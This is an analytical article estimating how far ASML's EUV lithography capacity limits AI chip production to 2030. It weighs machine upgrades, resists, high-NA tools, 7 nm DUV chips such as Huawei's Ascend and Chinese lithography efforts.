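Behind the calculations above is an identity, a statement that is true by definition:

$$\text{AI compute added} = \text{AI's share of exposures} \times \text{total exposures} \times \text{compute per exposure}.$$

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will add roughly 33 million H100e in 2026. That is about 26 gigawatts at 1.25 million H100e per gigawatt, and it would take about 53 million EUV exposures at Patel's figure of 2 million per gigawatt. A fleet of 320 machines running at his rate makes about 189 million exposures a year, so AI would use about 28 percent of them. Each of those exposures would yield about 0.6 H100e. AI's share could easily be ten points higher or lower, because many of this year's chips are Blackwells, which need different numbers of wafers, and nobody outside the industry knows how heavily the machines are used. Still,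 EUV machines make both leading-edge logic chips and DRAM, and 28 percent lies between AI's estimated 40 percent of TSMC's leading-edge wafers and the 20 percent assumed earlier for DRAM.

Much of the growth in AI chip production so far has come from shifting EUV exposures away from phones and PCs. If AI starts with 30 percent of exposures, reallocation can give it at most 3.3 times as many, however much its buyers pay. If other products keep half the exposures, AI can get only 1.7 times as many.

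How soon that room runs out depends on how fast total exposures and compute per exposure grow. Total exposures should grow about 20 percent a year from the number of machines alone, and about 30 percent when the new machines' higher speed is included. Compute per exposure is harder to forecast. Epoch AI finds that chips get about 1.6 times faster a year, but some of that comes from putting more silicon in each chip, which takes more exposures. ASML also says its customers are using EUV for more layers with each new generation of logic and DRAM, which raises the number of exposures per wafer. Compute per exposure will therefore probably grow less than 1.6 times a year.

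The next table assumes that buyers want 2.5 times as much new compute each year, that total exposures grow by 30 percent and that AI starts with 30 percent of them in 2026.

| Yearly growth in compute per exposure | Growth needed in AI's share | Years until AI uses half of all exposures | Years until AI uses all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.60× | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4× | 1.37× | 1.6 | 3.8 |
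| 1.6× | 1.20× | 2.8 | 6.5 |

In the middle row, AI would use half of all EUV exposures by 2028 and all of them by about 2030. Patel expects ASML to become the bottleneck in 2028 or 2029, which is within that range. In the top row, EUV capacity gets tight in 2027. In the bottom row, AI could keep growing at this pace into the 2030s, but only if it took over the machines that make everyone else's chips. When the limit arrives depends less on exactly how many machines ASML ships than on how much compute designers and chipmakers can get from each exposure.

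## Getting more chips from each EUV machine

The AI compute that one EUV machine adds in a year depends on how many wafers it exposes, how many passes each wafer needs and how much computing the finished chips can do:

$$\text{compute per machine} = \frac{\text{wafers exposed}}{\text{exposures per wafer}} \times \text{compute per finished wafer}.$$

ASML, chipmakers and chip designers are working on all of these. By 2030 an EUV machine could plausibly yield 2.5 to 12 times as much AI compute as in 2026. Most of that gain would come from better chip designs rather than lithography.

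### Brighter light and faster machines

An NXE:3800E rated at 220 wafers an hour spends 16.4 seconds on each wafer. If loading the wafer and moving between fields still takes about 10 seconds, as on the NXE:3400C, only about 6.4 seconds are spent on exposure.

The light source in the newest machines runs at 600 watts, according to Jacobs in *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts*. Raising it to 1,000 watts would cut exposure to 3.8 seconds per wafer, but rated throughput would rise only to about 260 wafers an hour. To reach its target of 330, ASML also has to cut handling time to about 7 seconds per wafer. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* accordingly lists new wafer and mask stages among the parts ASML needs, along with optics that transmit more light.

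The new source fires 100,000 tin droplets a second, almost twice as many as current sources, and hits each with three laser pulses. According to Tom's Hardware, no shipping machine uses three pulses, though Patel described them as if today's machines did. More droplets make more debris, so ASML needs a better way to clear it before it lands on the mask. The pellicle, a membrane that protects the mask, also has to survive the stronger light.

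A brighter source increases throughput more at higher doses. At 60 millijoules per square centimetre, twice the dose ASML uses for its ratings, it would raise the same machine's output from about 158 wafers an hour to 204. That is a gain of 29 percent, compared with 18 percent at the dose ASML uses.

ASML's fastest planned machines will not matter much by 2030. In April ASML said it could run a machine at 330 wafers an hour in 2031. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists a model rated at 300 for 2030 or 2031 and one at 330 for 2032 or 2033. Before then, the gain comes from the models rated at 230 and 260, which should raise the fleet's average rating by about a third between 2025 and the end of 2029.

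### Upgrades to installed machines

Upgrades are the quickest option. ASML said in July that many are mainly software and take little machine time. Demand for them is strong. ASML's third-quarter revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines was €3.3 billion, €400 million above its forecast, and upgrades accounted for most of the difference, according to *ASML Holding NV*.

The gain for the whole fleet is small, however. The NXE:3800E started at 195 wafers an hour in 2024, and ASML can now raise it to 230. If about 70 of these machines were in use at the end of 2025, all at the original speed, bringing them and the 65 machines from 2026 up to 230 would add less than 3 percent to the fleet's rated capacity at the end of 2029. If ASML could bring every NXE:3800E up to 260, the gain would be about 7 percent.

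### Lower doses and better resists

The 30-millijoule dose used to rate EUV machines is enough only for patterns that repeat every 60 nm or more, according to SemiWiki. At 80 millijoules, a machine with a 375-watt source would print only 80 wafers an hour. Frederick Chen (2026) estimated from an SK Hynix filing that production machines effectively expose fewer than 100 wafers an hour. The estimate is an outsider's inference, published in *Exposing EUV*, a newsletter that focuses on the technology's defects, but it is close to the 75 wafers an hour that Patel assumed.

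Chipmakers can't simply lower the dose of light, because random variation in where photons land would then spoil more of the pattern. When the resist absorbs 20 millijoules per square centimetre, a 2 nm by 2 nm square absorbs about 54 photons on average. The typical random variation is the square root of that number, about 7 photons or 14 percent. Halving the dose raises this to 19 percent. Holes then fail to open in spots that get too little light, while too high a dose can merge neighbouring holes.

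Chen's *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process* reports failures at a rate of parts per million in experiments on 22 nm wide holes in a layer of a 3 nm process. Even one failure in a million would mean a thousand faults on a die with a billion such holes. More light doesn't fully solve the problem. The photons knock electrons loose in the resist, and according to SemiWiki's calculations, the randomness of those electrons stops falling at high doses.

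A more sensitive resist needs less light to print the same pattern, but the pattern is usually less sharp or has rougher edges. Rich Wise of the equipment maker Lam Research told Semiconductor Engineering that researchers often report good results on two of these three properties and neglect the third. Lam deposits a metal-oxide resist as a vapour instead of spinning it on as a liquid, which it says reduces the light needed. Irresistible Materials, a resist company, uses molecules about a tenth of the usual size.

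The Belgian research institute imec has found a cheaper improvement. Chipmakers bake the wafer after exposure, usually in ordinary air. Raising the oxygen in that air from 21 to 50 percent made metal-oxide resists 15 to 20 percent faster, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unlocks lever for EUV dose reduction* (2026). If that allows a 15 percent lower dose, the machine in the example above, running at 60 millijoules, would print about 9 percent more wafers. Imec got the result on a research tool, and makers of baking equipment would have to adapt their products before a factory could use the method.

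Better pellicles would also let more light reach the wafer. Current ones transmit a little over 90 percent, and carbon nanotube pellicles up to 97 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. Light crosses the pellicle twice, on its way to and from the mask, so the improvement would put up to 16 percent more light on the wafer ($0.97^2 / 0.90^2$). Mitsui Chemicals planned to start selling nanotube pellicles in 2026.

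Directed self-assembly is a more radical approach in which the chipmaker prints a rough pattern at a low dose, then coats it with polymers that arrange themselves into regular shapes along it and repair the rough edges. SemiAnalysis argues in an analysis of Intel's planned 14A process that this would let machines run close to their maximum speed. The technique works best for repetitive patterns, and the polymers can introduce defects.

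Even if all of these work, doses may not fall overall, because each new process prints finer patterns that need more light. By 2030, better resists might only offset this increase, or they might raise output by perhaps 10 percent.

### Uptime and yield

At Patel's figures of 75 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime, an EUV machine rated at 150 wafers an hour exposes 45 percent of what it could if it ran nonstop at its rated speed. Better maintenance can close little of that gap, since raising uptime from 90 to 95 percent would increase output by less than 6 percent. High doses and waiting account for some of the rest. A 3 nm wafer returns to an EUV machine about 20 times, with steps in other equipment in between, and if that equipment falls behind, the EUV machine sits idle.

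Once EUV machines are the scarcest equipment in the factory, it makes sense to buy extra etching and deposition tools so that the EUV machines always have wafers waiting. Each wafer would then take longer to finish, which chipmakers dislike but would probably accept. Reaching 56 percent of the rated maximum would raise output by a quarter, and one machine reached about 76 percent in the best week on record by 2022. If Chen is right that doses explain most of the gap between actual and rated output, there is less idle time to remove, but brighter sources and better resists would help more.

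Raising yield from 70 to 77 percent gives a factory a tenth more working chips without any extra exposures. However, AI chips will be moving to 2 nm during these years, and new processes usually start with low yields, so average yield may not rise.

### When high-NA machines save time

Optics with a higher numerical aperture (NA) collect light over a wider angle and can print finer detail. ASML's standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and print features down to 13 nm in one exposure. Its high-NA machines have an NA of 0.55 and print features down to 8 nm, so one exposure can replace several coarser ones. ASML says customers have reported going from three masks to one and from about 100 process steps to 10.

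The drawback of high-NA machines is that their field is half the size of a standard EUV machine's, at about 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 square millimetres. The H100's logic die measures 814 square millimetres. A chipmaker has to print a die that large in two halves and stitch them together, or a designer has to split it into smaller dies. Stitching slows the current high-NA model, the EXE:5200B, from 175 wafers an hour to 135.

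The table compares those speeds, which ASML gives for a dose of 50 millijoules, with a standard machine printing 220 wafers an hour at 30 millijoules. A figure above 1 means the high-NA machine finishes more layers per hour.

| Standard exposures that one high-NA exposure replaces | Small dies | Large stitched dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8× | 0.6× |
| 2 | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| 3 | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| 4 | 3.2× | 2.5× |

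High-NA therefore saves machine time wherever it replaces at least two standard exposures. Van Gerven (2025), in *Semianalysis upholds its high-NA EUV cost-effectiveness analysis*, reports, based on IBM data, that one high-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a standard one, so high-NA saves money only when it replaces three or more. During a shortage, chipmakers might accept the extra cost of replacing two.

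That could still leave the industry with fewer chips, because ASML builds both kinds of machine with the same staff and factory space. A high-NA machine costs about twice as much as a standard one and weighs 150 tonnes, and Intel says 250 engineers need six months to assemble it on site. If building one takes ASML as much capacity as building two standard machines, the gains in the table halve. High-NA would then raise total output only where it replaces three exposures on small dies or four on stitched ones.

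Intel already uses high-NA machines for some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors, with yields matching those of standard machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Samsung plans to use them in volume production of DRAM by 2028 (ASML, 2026), and SK Hynix has the same target year. High-NA can help AI soonest in DRAM production, because DRAM dies are small enough to need no stitching and memory takes around 40 percent of the EUV exposures for an AI chip.

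TSMC, which makes nearly all AI logic dies, intends to start volume production with high-NA only in 2030, according to its joint announcement with ASML (2026). The announcement also sets out a plan to end stitching by moving from 6-inch to 12-inch masks, with a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, expects the larger masks to raise the machines' productivity by 40 percent (TechSpot, *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks*, 2026).

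In early 2024 ASML planned to deliver 20 high-NA machines a year by 2028. Perhaps 50 to 60 could be working by the end of 2029, alongside about 700 standard ones. If each matched the output of two standard machines, they would add about 15 percent to EUV output. Some will be used for development, so 10 percent is a more reasonable upper estimate.

### Printing fewer EUV layers

Chipmakers have been trying to cut EUV exposures for years. In 2023 Applied Materials launched Sculpta, a machine that uses an angled beam to stretch printed features in one direction. This can bring two features close enough together to avoid a second exposure. *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) discussed how much EUV spending Sculpta might save. Despite such savings, the number of EUV layers has risen with each generation.

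TSMC's plans could increase the number of exposures. It will make A16 and A14, its next two processes after 2 nm, without high-NA machines, and will print the finest layers with several standard exposures instead. Software offsets some of the increase by adjusting the mask's pattern to correct for distortion, which lets one exposure print finer detail.

Designers can also move parts of a chip that gain little from a 3 nm process, such as the circuits that connect it to other components, onto separate dies made with an older process. Moving a fifth of Rubin's 3 nm silicon to a process with half as many EUV layers would save 110,000 of the 2 million EUV exposures that Patel estimates per gigawatt, or 5.5 percent.

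### More compute from the same silicon

Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its chips for less precise arithmetic, which needs smaller circuits. According to Patel, it optimised the A100 for 16-bit numbers, the H100's generation for 8-bit numbers, and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second and halves the data that memory has to deliver for each number.

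The gain from lower precision depends on AI models tolerating the rounding. Patel says two leading Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek, use 8-bit numbers, so they benefit little from faster 4-bit circuits. Precision also can't fall much further, since a 2-bit number has only four possible values.

Other design changes have mattered at least as much. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the H200, partly because it uses two large logic dies instead of one. The gain per die is still about fourfold, although both chips use 5 nm-class processes, and much of it comes from faster memory and faster links between chips. That step was unusually large. The gain from the GB300 to Rubin is much smaller, and part of it comes from moving to 3 nm, which uses more EUV layers.

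A cautious estimate is that better use of the silicon speeds up chips about 1.2-fold a year. Chip speed has grown about 1.6-fold a year over the long run, but some of that gain came from putting more silicon in each chip. Between the H100 and Blackwell, Nvidia doubled the number of large dies per chip in about two and a half years, or about 1.3-fold a year, and dividing 1.6 by 1.3 gives about 1.2. The high estimate is 1.5-fold a year, which assumes that lower precision and better memory keep delivering large gains.

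### The combined gain by 2030

The table multiplies these gains for 2030, relative to 2026.

| Source of gain | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Faster new machines in the fleet | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Upgrades to installed machines | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Resists, pellicles and dose | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Less waiting | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Yield | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Exposures per wafer, including high-NA | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| **Working chips per machine** | **1.2** | **2.4** |
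| Compute per unit of silicon, over four years | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| **Compute per machine** | **2.6** | **12** |

In the low case, new processes need about a tenth more exposures per wafer, and better resists only offset higher doses. The high case requires nearly every improvement to work, and it probably counts some gains twice, because the gains from less waiting and lower doses partly overlap. Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year doesn't include such improvements. The gain in working chips would raise it to roughly 250 to 470 gigawatts if AI got every machine.

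The number of machines at work will also rise, from about 320 to between 690 and 750, or 2.2-fold to 2.3-fold. If AI's share of exposures goes from 30 to 50 percent as well, yearly additions of compute grow by

$$2.6 \times 2.2 \times 1.7 \approx 9 \quad \text{to} \quad 12 \times 2.3 \times 1.7 \approx 47$$

times in four years. That is 1.7-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Growth of 2.5-fold a year, the pace of sales since 2024, would require a 39-fold increase, which is near the top of the range. Threefold growth would require 81-fold. To reach that by 2030, chipmakers would need almost every estimate in the high column to come true, and they would have to use nearly all of the world's EUV machines for AI.

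## Making AI chips without EUV

If ASML can't build enough EUV machines, AI companies could buy chips that don't need them. Chipmakers can make 7 nm chips using only older DUV machines. TSMC did this when it introduced 7 nm, and Chinese firms do it today because ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The Chinese government and several companies are also trying to build machines that could replace ASML's.

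### Printing one layer in several passes

The best DUV machines are called immersion machines because they keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. One exposure can print lines about 40 nm wide with 40 nm gaps, which was enough for processes down to 28 nm. From 20 nm on, the features were too close together to print with one mask, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*, so chipmakers began splitting a layer's pattern between several masks, a technique called multi-patterning.

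In the simplest version, the chipmaker prints every other line and etches them into a hard layer underneath. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the missing lines in the gaps with a second mask, and etches again. Each mask's lines are 80 nm apart, but the finished lines are 40 nm apart.

Another method needs only one exposure to make the lines. The chipmaker prints coarse lines, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. Removing the original lines leaves two thin lines in place of each one, and repeating the process leaves four. This makes only regular parallel lines, so the chipmaker needs more masks to cut them to length.

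ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip with immersion machines and 9 with EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, said that some layers could take as many as 13 passes without EUV (eeNews Europe, *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*). ASML was trying to sell EUV machines, but it also sells immersion machines, so it had less reason to exaggerate than a company selling only EUV machines would.

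Each pass also has to line up with the earlier ones. The Chip Collective's *How To Write Small and Do Other Things Small Part 2*, a personal blog post, reports that modern immersion machines align nearly all exposures to within 1.5 nm. If two masks each miss their target by up to that much, independently, the gap between their lines can be off by about 2.1 nm ($1.5 \times \sqrt{2}$), about a tenth of a 20 nm gap. Wires that are too close together slow each other's signals, and designers have to allow for the worst case. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow*, GlobalFoundries manager Jamie Schaeffer gave this as one reason wiring limited the speed of 7 nm chips.

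Each extra pass can also ruin dies. If each of the 25 extra steps spoiled 0.5 percent of the dies, about 12 percent would be lost ($1 - 0.995^{25}$).

The cost is bearable, however. According to SemiWiki, printing a layer with two DUV passes is much cheaper than one EUV exposure and uses half the energy, and even four passes use slightly less energy. In *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, Frederick Chen proposes printing a wiring layer for processes beyond 2 nm with five DUV masks and no EUV. Nobody has shown that this works in a factory, but the industry has underestimated DUV before, when it expected 193 nm light to reach its limit at the 45 nm process.

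### The argument for 7 nm and Patel's reply

In the March 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that data-centre developers had got around the slow grid by using less efficient generators, and asked whether chipmakers could similarly fall back on the older 7 nm process. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. He put the B100, a Blackwell chip, at a little over 1,000 trillion, about three times as many. Some of that gain came from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy. He guessed that the world could make about as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm ones, perhaps 150,000 a month, and that they might add 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI chips even if each did half as much computing as a 3 nm wafer.

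His comparison understates the case, because a Blackwell chip contains two large logic dies and the A100 has only one. By his figures, the gain per die is about 1.6-fold.

Patel granted that companies might do this if they became desperate enough for compute, but he thought it unlikely on a large scale. He objected that 16-bit speed is a poor measure because Nvidia's newer chips use less precise numbers. That objection is weak, because a new 7 nm chip could also use less precise numbers.

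His stronger objection is that weaker chips have to send more data to one another, so they spend more of their time waiting. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, ran its model for customers across 160 GPUs at a time. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between chips in a rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. A denser process fits more of the work on one chip, so less data has to cross the slower links.

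To show how much this matters, Dylan Patel compared Blackwell with Hopper, the H100's generation. He said that when they run DeepSeek's model or Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second for each user, Blackwell does about 20 times as much work, though its rated speed is only two or three times higher. But he noted that Nvidia makes both generations on essentially the same process node, so the gap shows how much designers can gain from faster links and memory without a smaller node. This supports Dwarkesh Patel's side of the argument.

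The figure also depends on the speed and software chosen for the test. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements of one Blackwell rack at about 35 tokens a second per user. Changing only the software raised output per GPU from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second. Patel said some of Rubin's improvements couldn't be moved to a 7 nm chip, but he didn't say which.

He also argued that any packaging technique that works at 7 nm, such as joining more dies, works at 3 nm too. This would hardly matter if only 3 nm wafers were scarce, because 7 nm chips would then add to the supply. But packaging and HBM are also scarce, and a memory stack used with a 7 nm die can't be used with a 3 nm die.

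### Compute per 7 nm wafer

Huawei's Ascend 950 is the most useful example of a modern 7 nm design. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes it with DUV machines on a 7 nm-class process called N+3. The chip has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each and, according to Epoch AI, provides about 0.5 H100e of computing power.

The number of working chips on a wafer depends heavily on the size of the dies. If defects land at random, with $D$ of them per unit of area, the share of dies of area $A$ that escape is

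$$Y = e^{-AD}.$$

For illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that rate to larger dies.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies that fit on a wafer | Share that work | Working silicon per wafer (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | about 460 | 70% | 44,000 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 20,000 |
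| Ascend 910C (2025) | 665 | 80 | 18% | 9,500 |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 6,500 |

Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller than the 910C's. With 35 percent of dies working, a wafer gives 50 working dies, enough for 25 chips with a combined computing power of about 13 H100e. On a mature line where 70 percent of the dies worked, a wafer would give about 25 H100e.

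SemiAnalysis estimates that 109,000 3 nm wafers would make 700,000 Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. If the same ratio holds for 8-bit arithmetic, a Rubin is worth about 9 H100e and a 3 nm wafer about 55. So a 7 nm wafer supplies a quarter to a half as much compute as a 3 nm wafer. The real gap is probably wider, because some of the 109,000 wafers probably go to the processors and switches in Rubin systems.

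At 25 H100e a wafer, 150,000 wafers a month would yield 45 million H100e a year, more than the 33 million or so that all chipmakers are on course to add in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 2.1 kilowatts each, so 45 million would draw about 95 gigawatts. Nvidia's Blackwell chips would provide the same computing power using 36 gigawatts. Dwarkesh Patel's guess of 50 to 100 gigawatts is therefore about right for electricity use, but measuring chip output in gigawatts overstates the computing power of inefficient chips.

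### Why 7 nm chips would still need EUV

Those 45 million H100e would take 90 million chips. With 144 GB of HBM each, as in the better version of the Ascend 950, the chips would need about 13 billion GB, more than seven times what Epoch AI's estimates imply Nvidia will use in 2026. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make their newest DRAM with EUV, so moving logic to DUV removes only part of a chip's need for EUV machines.

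Memory accounts for about 40 percent of the EUV exposures for a Rubin chip, which is made at 3 nm. A 7 nm chip with logic made without EUV still needs EUV exposures for its memory. If it needs $r$ times as much memory as the 3 nm chip for the same job, it uses $0.4r$ times as many EUV exposures, so switching to 7 nm saves EUV capacity only if $r$ is below 2.5.

The switch saves no exposures for jobs limited by arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, so $r$ is 2.7 and $0.4r$ is about 1.1. For jobs limited by memory speed, such as writing answers from long documents, Huawei's chips deliver about as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Nvidia's, so $r$ is about 1 and the switch saves 60 percent of the exposures.

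Huawei has also designed a chip, the 950PR, that avoids HBM. It handles prefill, the stage in which a chip reads a user's request before answering it. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth, so Huawei pairs the chip with 128 GB of what Epoch AI believes is close to ordinary phone memory. Because such memory uses a third or a quarter as much wafer area per gigabyte as HBM, a design like this would need less than half the EUV exposures of a 3 nm chip for the same arithmetic. It is the most promising form of the 7 nm workaround, but it suits only prefill.

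DRAM makers can also do without EUV entirely. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is already producing HBM without access to EUV machines, but China's HBM is about two generations behind the leaders'.

### Huawei as a test

Export controls have forced Huawei to make AI chips without EUV. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. It estimates that Huawei's chips will supply 880,000 H100 equivalents of compute, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Nvidia's will supply.

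Memory seems to limit Huawei's AI chip production more than logic wafers do. At 25 chips a wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 43,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even at half the assumed yield, the chips would use less than two months of SMIC's output. Chinese HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of this year's Ascends, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM or on slower memory. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still make only about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

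TechInsights doubted in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 would work for data-centre chips at all, because large dies would have very low yields. Huawei's smaller dies are one way to address this, but joining more of them makes packaging harder. Huawei plans to double the Ascend's performance with each of the next two generations, in 2027 and 2028. SMIC's next process is only about 20 percent denser, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package.

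Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, over five times as many as the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's Blackwell rack. Each Ascend is about a third as fast as a Blackwell, so Huawei's system has almost twice the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Optical cables let Huawei treat 16 racks as one machine, which partly answers Patel's point about slow links. But each chip's connection is still less than half as fast as Blackwell's, and poor software wastes some of the speed. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

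Huawei plans to stack two logic dies in each of its Ascend chips from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. In its 2026 phone chip, the technique raised the number of transistors per unit of footprint by 54 percent and cut power use by 41 percent. Stacking shortens the wires and eases the data-movement problem, but each chip still uses two dies' worth of wafer. Stacking therefore increases the speed of one chip much more than the total compute a fab can supply.

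China's Horinger data centre has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's power from satellite images of the cooling equipment and its chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that it has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so Horinger's capacity probably overstates what China can make by itself.

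The comparison also understates what 7 nm can do, because Huawei has poor access to memory, immature software and a foundry with low yields. TSMC could make the same dies with better yields, and Nvidia or Google could design better ones. Huawei's experience shows that DUV can produce usable AI chips, and that a company that gets around the shortage of advanced logic soon runs short of memory.

### New lithography machines

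China is trying to replace both ASML's DUV and EUV machines. It began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to Li (2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). It makes about five a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Patel expects China to be able to make all its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he called that number a shot in the dark.

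China's EUV machine is much further away. Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but according to James, it still hadn't made a working chip as of August 2026. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The team's main difficulty is making mirrors as precise as those from Zeiss.

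The light source is also a problem. In autumn 2026 the Chinese company Landau Flint showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). Its staff expected to need three to five years to reach series production, mainly to raise the power and keep the source running steadily. The company's website also lists a low-power model rated at more than 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. If an ASML machine that exposes a wafer in 6.4 seconds with 600 watts had only 15, the exposure would take over four minutes. With 10 seconds of handling per wafer, the machine would print about 13 wafers an hour instead of 220.

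ASML's history suggests that China would need years to get from a working EUV machine to mass production. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019. According to Patel, ASML had EUV working to some degree in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. In 2016 its machines had 80-watt sources, printed 75 wafers an hour and were available 70 to 80 percent of the time. Chipmakers could print fine patterns with them, but wanted 250 watts before relying on them in a factory. If China makes its first EUV chips between 2028 and 2030 and then needs another five to seven years, mass production would start between 2033 and 2037. China could move faster, because its engineers can copy a design they know works.

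Canon's alternative, nanoimprint lithography, presses a patterned stamp into the resist instead of projecting an image onto it. Canon began selling a machine for it in 2023 and says it can print lines 14 nm wide. Because the stamp touches the wafer, a speck of dust can damage both, and aligning one layer with the next is difficult. Chipmakers have seen it mainly as a tool for flash memory, which has repetitive patterns and can tolerate some faults. It might eventually free a few EUV machines by taking over some memory layers, but it is poorly suited to logic dies as large as an AI chip's.

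Particle accelerators could supply more light. Electrons moving at nearly the speed of light give off EUV when magnets make them wiggle, and one accelerator could feed several lithography machines. In late 2025, the American start-up xLight aimed to have a prototype by about 2028. An accelerator would replace only the light source, so chipmakers would still need ASML's optics and stages. Because handling takes 10 seconds per wafer, even unlimited light would raise the output of the machine above from 220 wafers an hour to at most 360. The gain would be larger at the higher doses that factories use.

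Substrate, another American start-up, wants to replace the whole machine with one that prints with X-rays from an accelerator. It announced itself in October 2025 with about $100 million in funding and a plan to make chips in its own fabs by 2028. X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV, so they can in principle print very fine detail. The hard parts are alignment, defects and speed, which a sample of printed lines doesn't test. Substrate's plan would take it from first samples to volume production in three years, several times faster than ASML did it and with far less money.

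### What could add capacity by 2030

Based on the earlier estimates, factories using EUV could add roughly 300 million to 1.5 billion H100e in 2030 if AI chips got half of all EUV exposures. The table compares the alternatives with that range. Its 7 nm rows assume 25 H100e per wafer and enough memory.

| Option | Possible output in 2030 (million H100e) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 wafers a month on existing 7 nm lines | 15 | memory, other customers |
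| 300,000 wafers a month in new 7 nm fabs | 90 | memory, clean rooms |
| Huawei with Chinese memory | 12–18 | memory |
| Chinese EUV machines | about 0 | mirrors, light, reliability |
| Nanoimprint, X-rays | about 0 | defects, alignment, speed |
| Accelerator light sources | small, through faster EUV machines | no production system yet |

The Huawei figure is Epoch AI's estimate, which assumes an optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production. The new 7 nm fabs are a hypothetical crash programme, and the supply of DUV machines wouldn't limit it. If an immersion machine exposed 150 wafers an hour around the clock, 300,000 wafers a month with 34 passes each would need about 93 machines, fewer than ASML sells in a year. But the fabs would take three to five years to build and would compete with 2 nm and 3 nm fabs for construction workers and money. At 144 GB per chip, their chips would also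 need about 15 times as much HBM as Nvidia uses now, so most would have to be prefill chips with ordinary memory.

Cost is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. Spread over five years, with electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $2 an hour per H100e, before interest and staff. Renting a Blackwell at $2.30 to $3 an hour works out to only $0.90 to $1.20 per H100e. Blackwell rents would therefore have to roughly double before 7 nm chips broke even on arithmetic-heavy work. That is plausible in a severe shortage, since some AI companies were already paying $2.40 an hour for H100s in early 2026. For work limited by memory speed, Epoch AI's rough prices suggest that the Ascend 950 already matches Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar.

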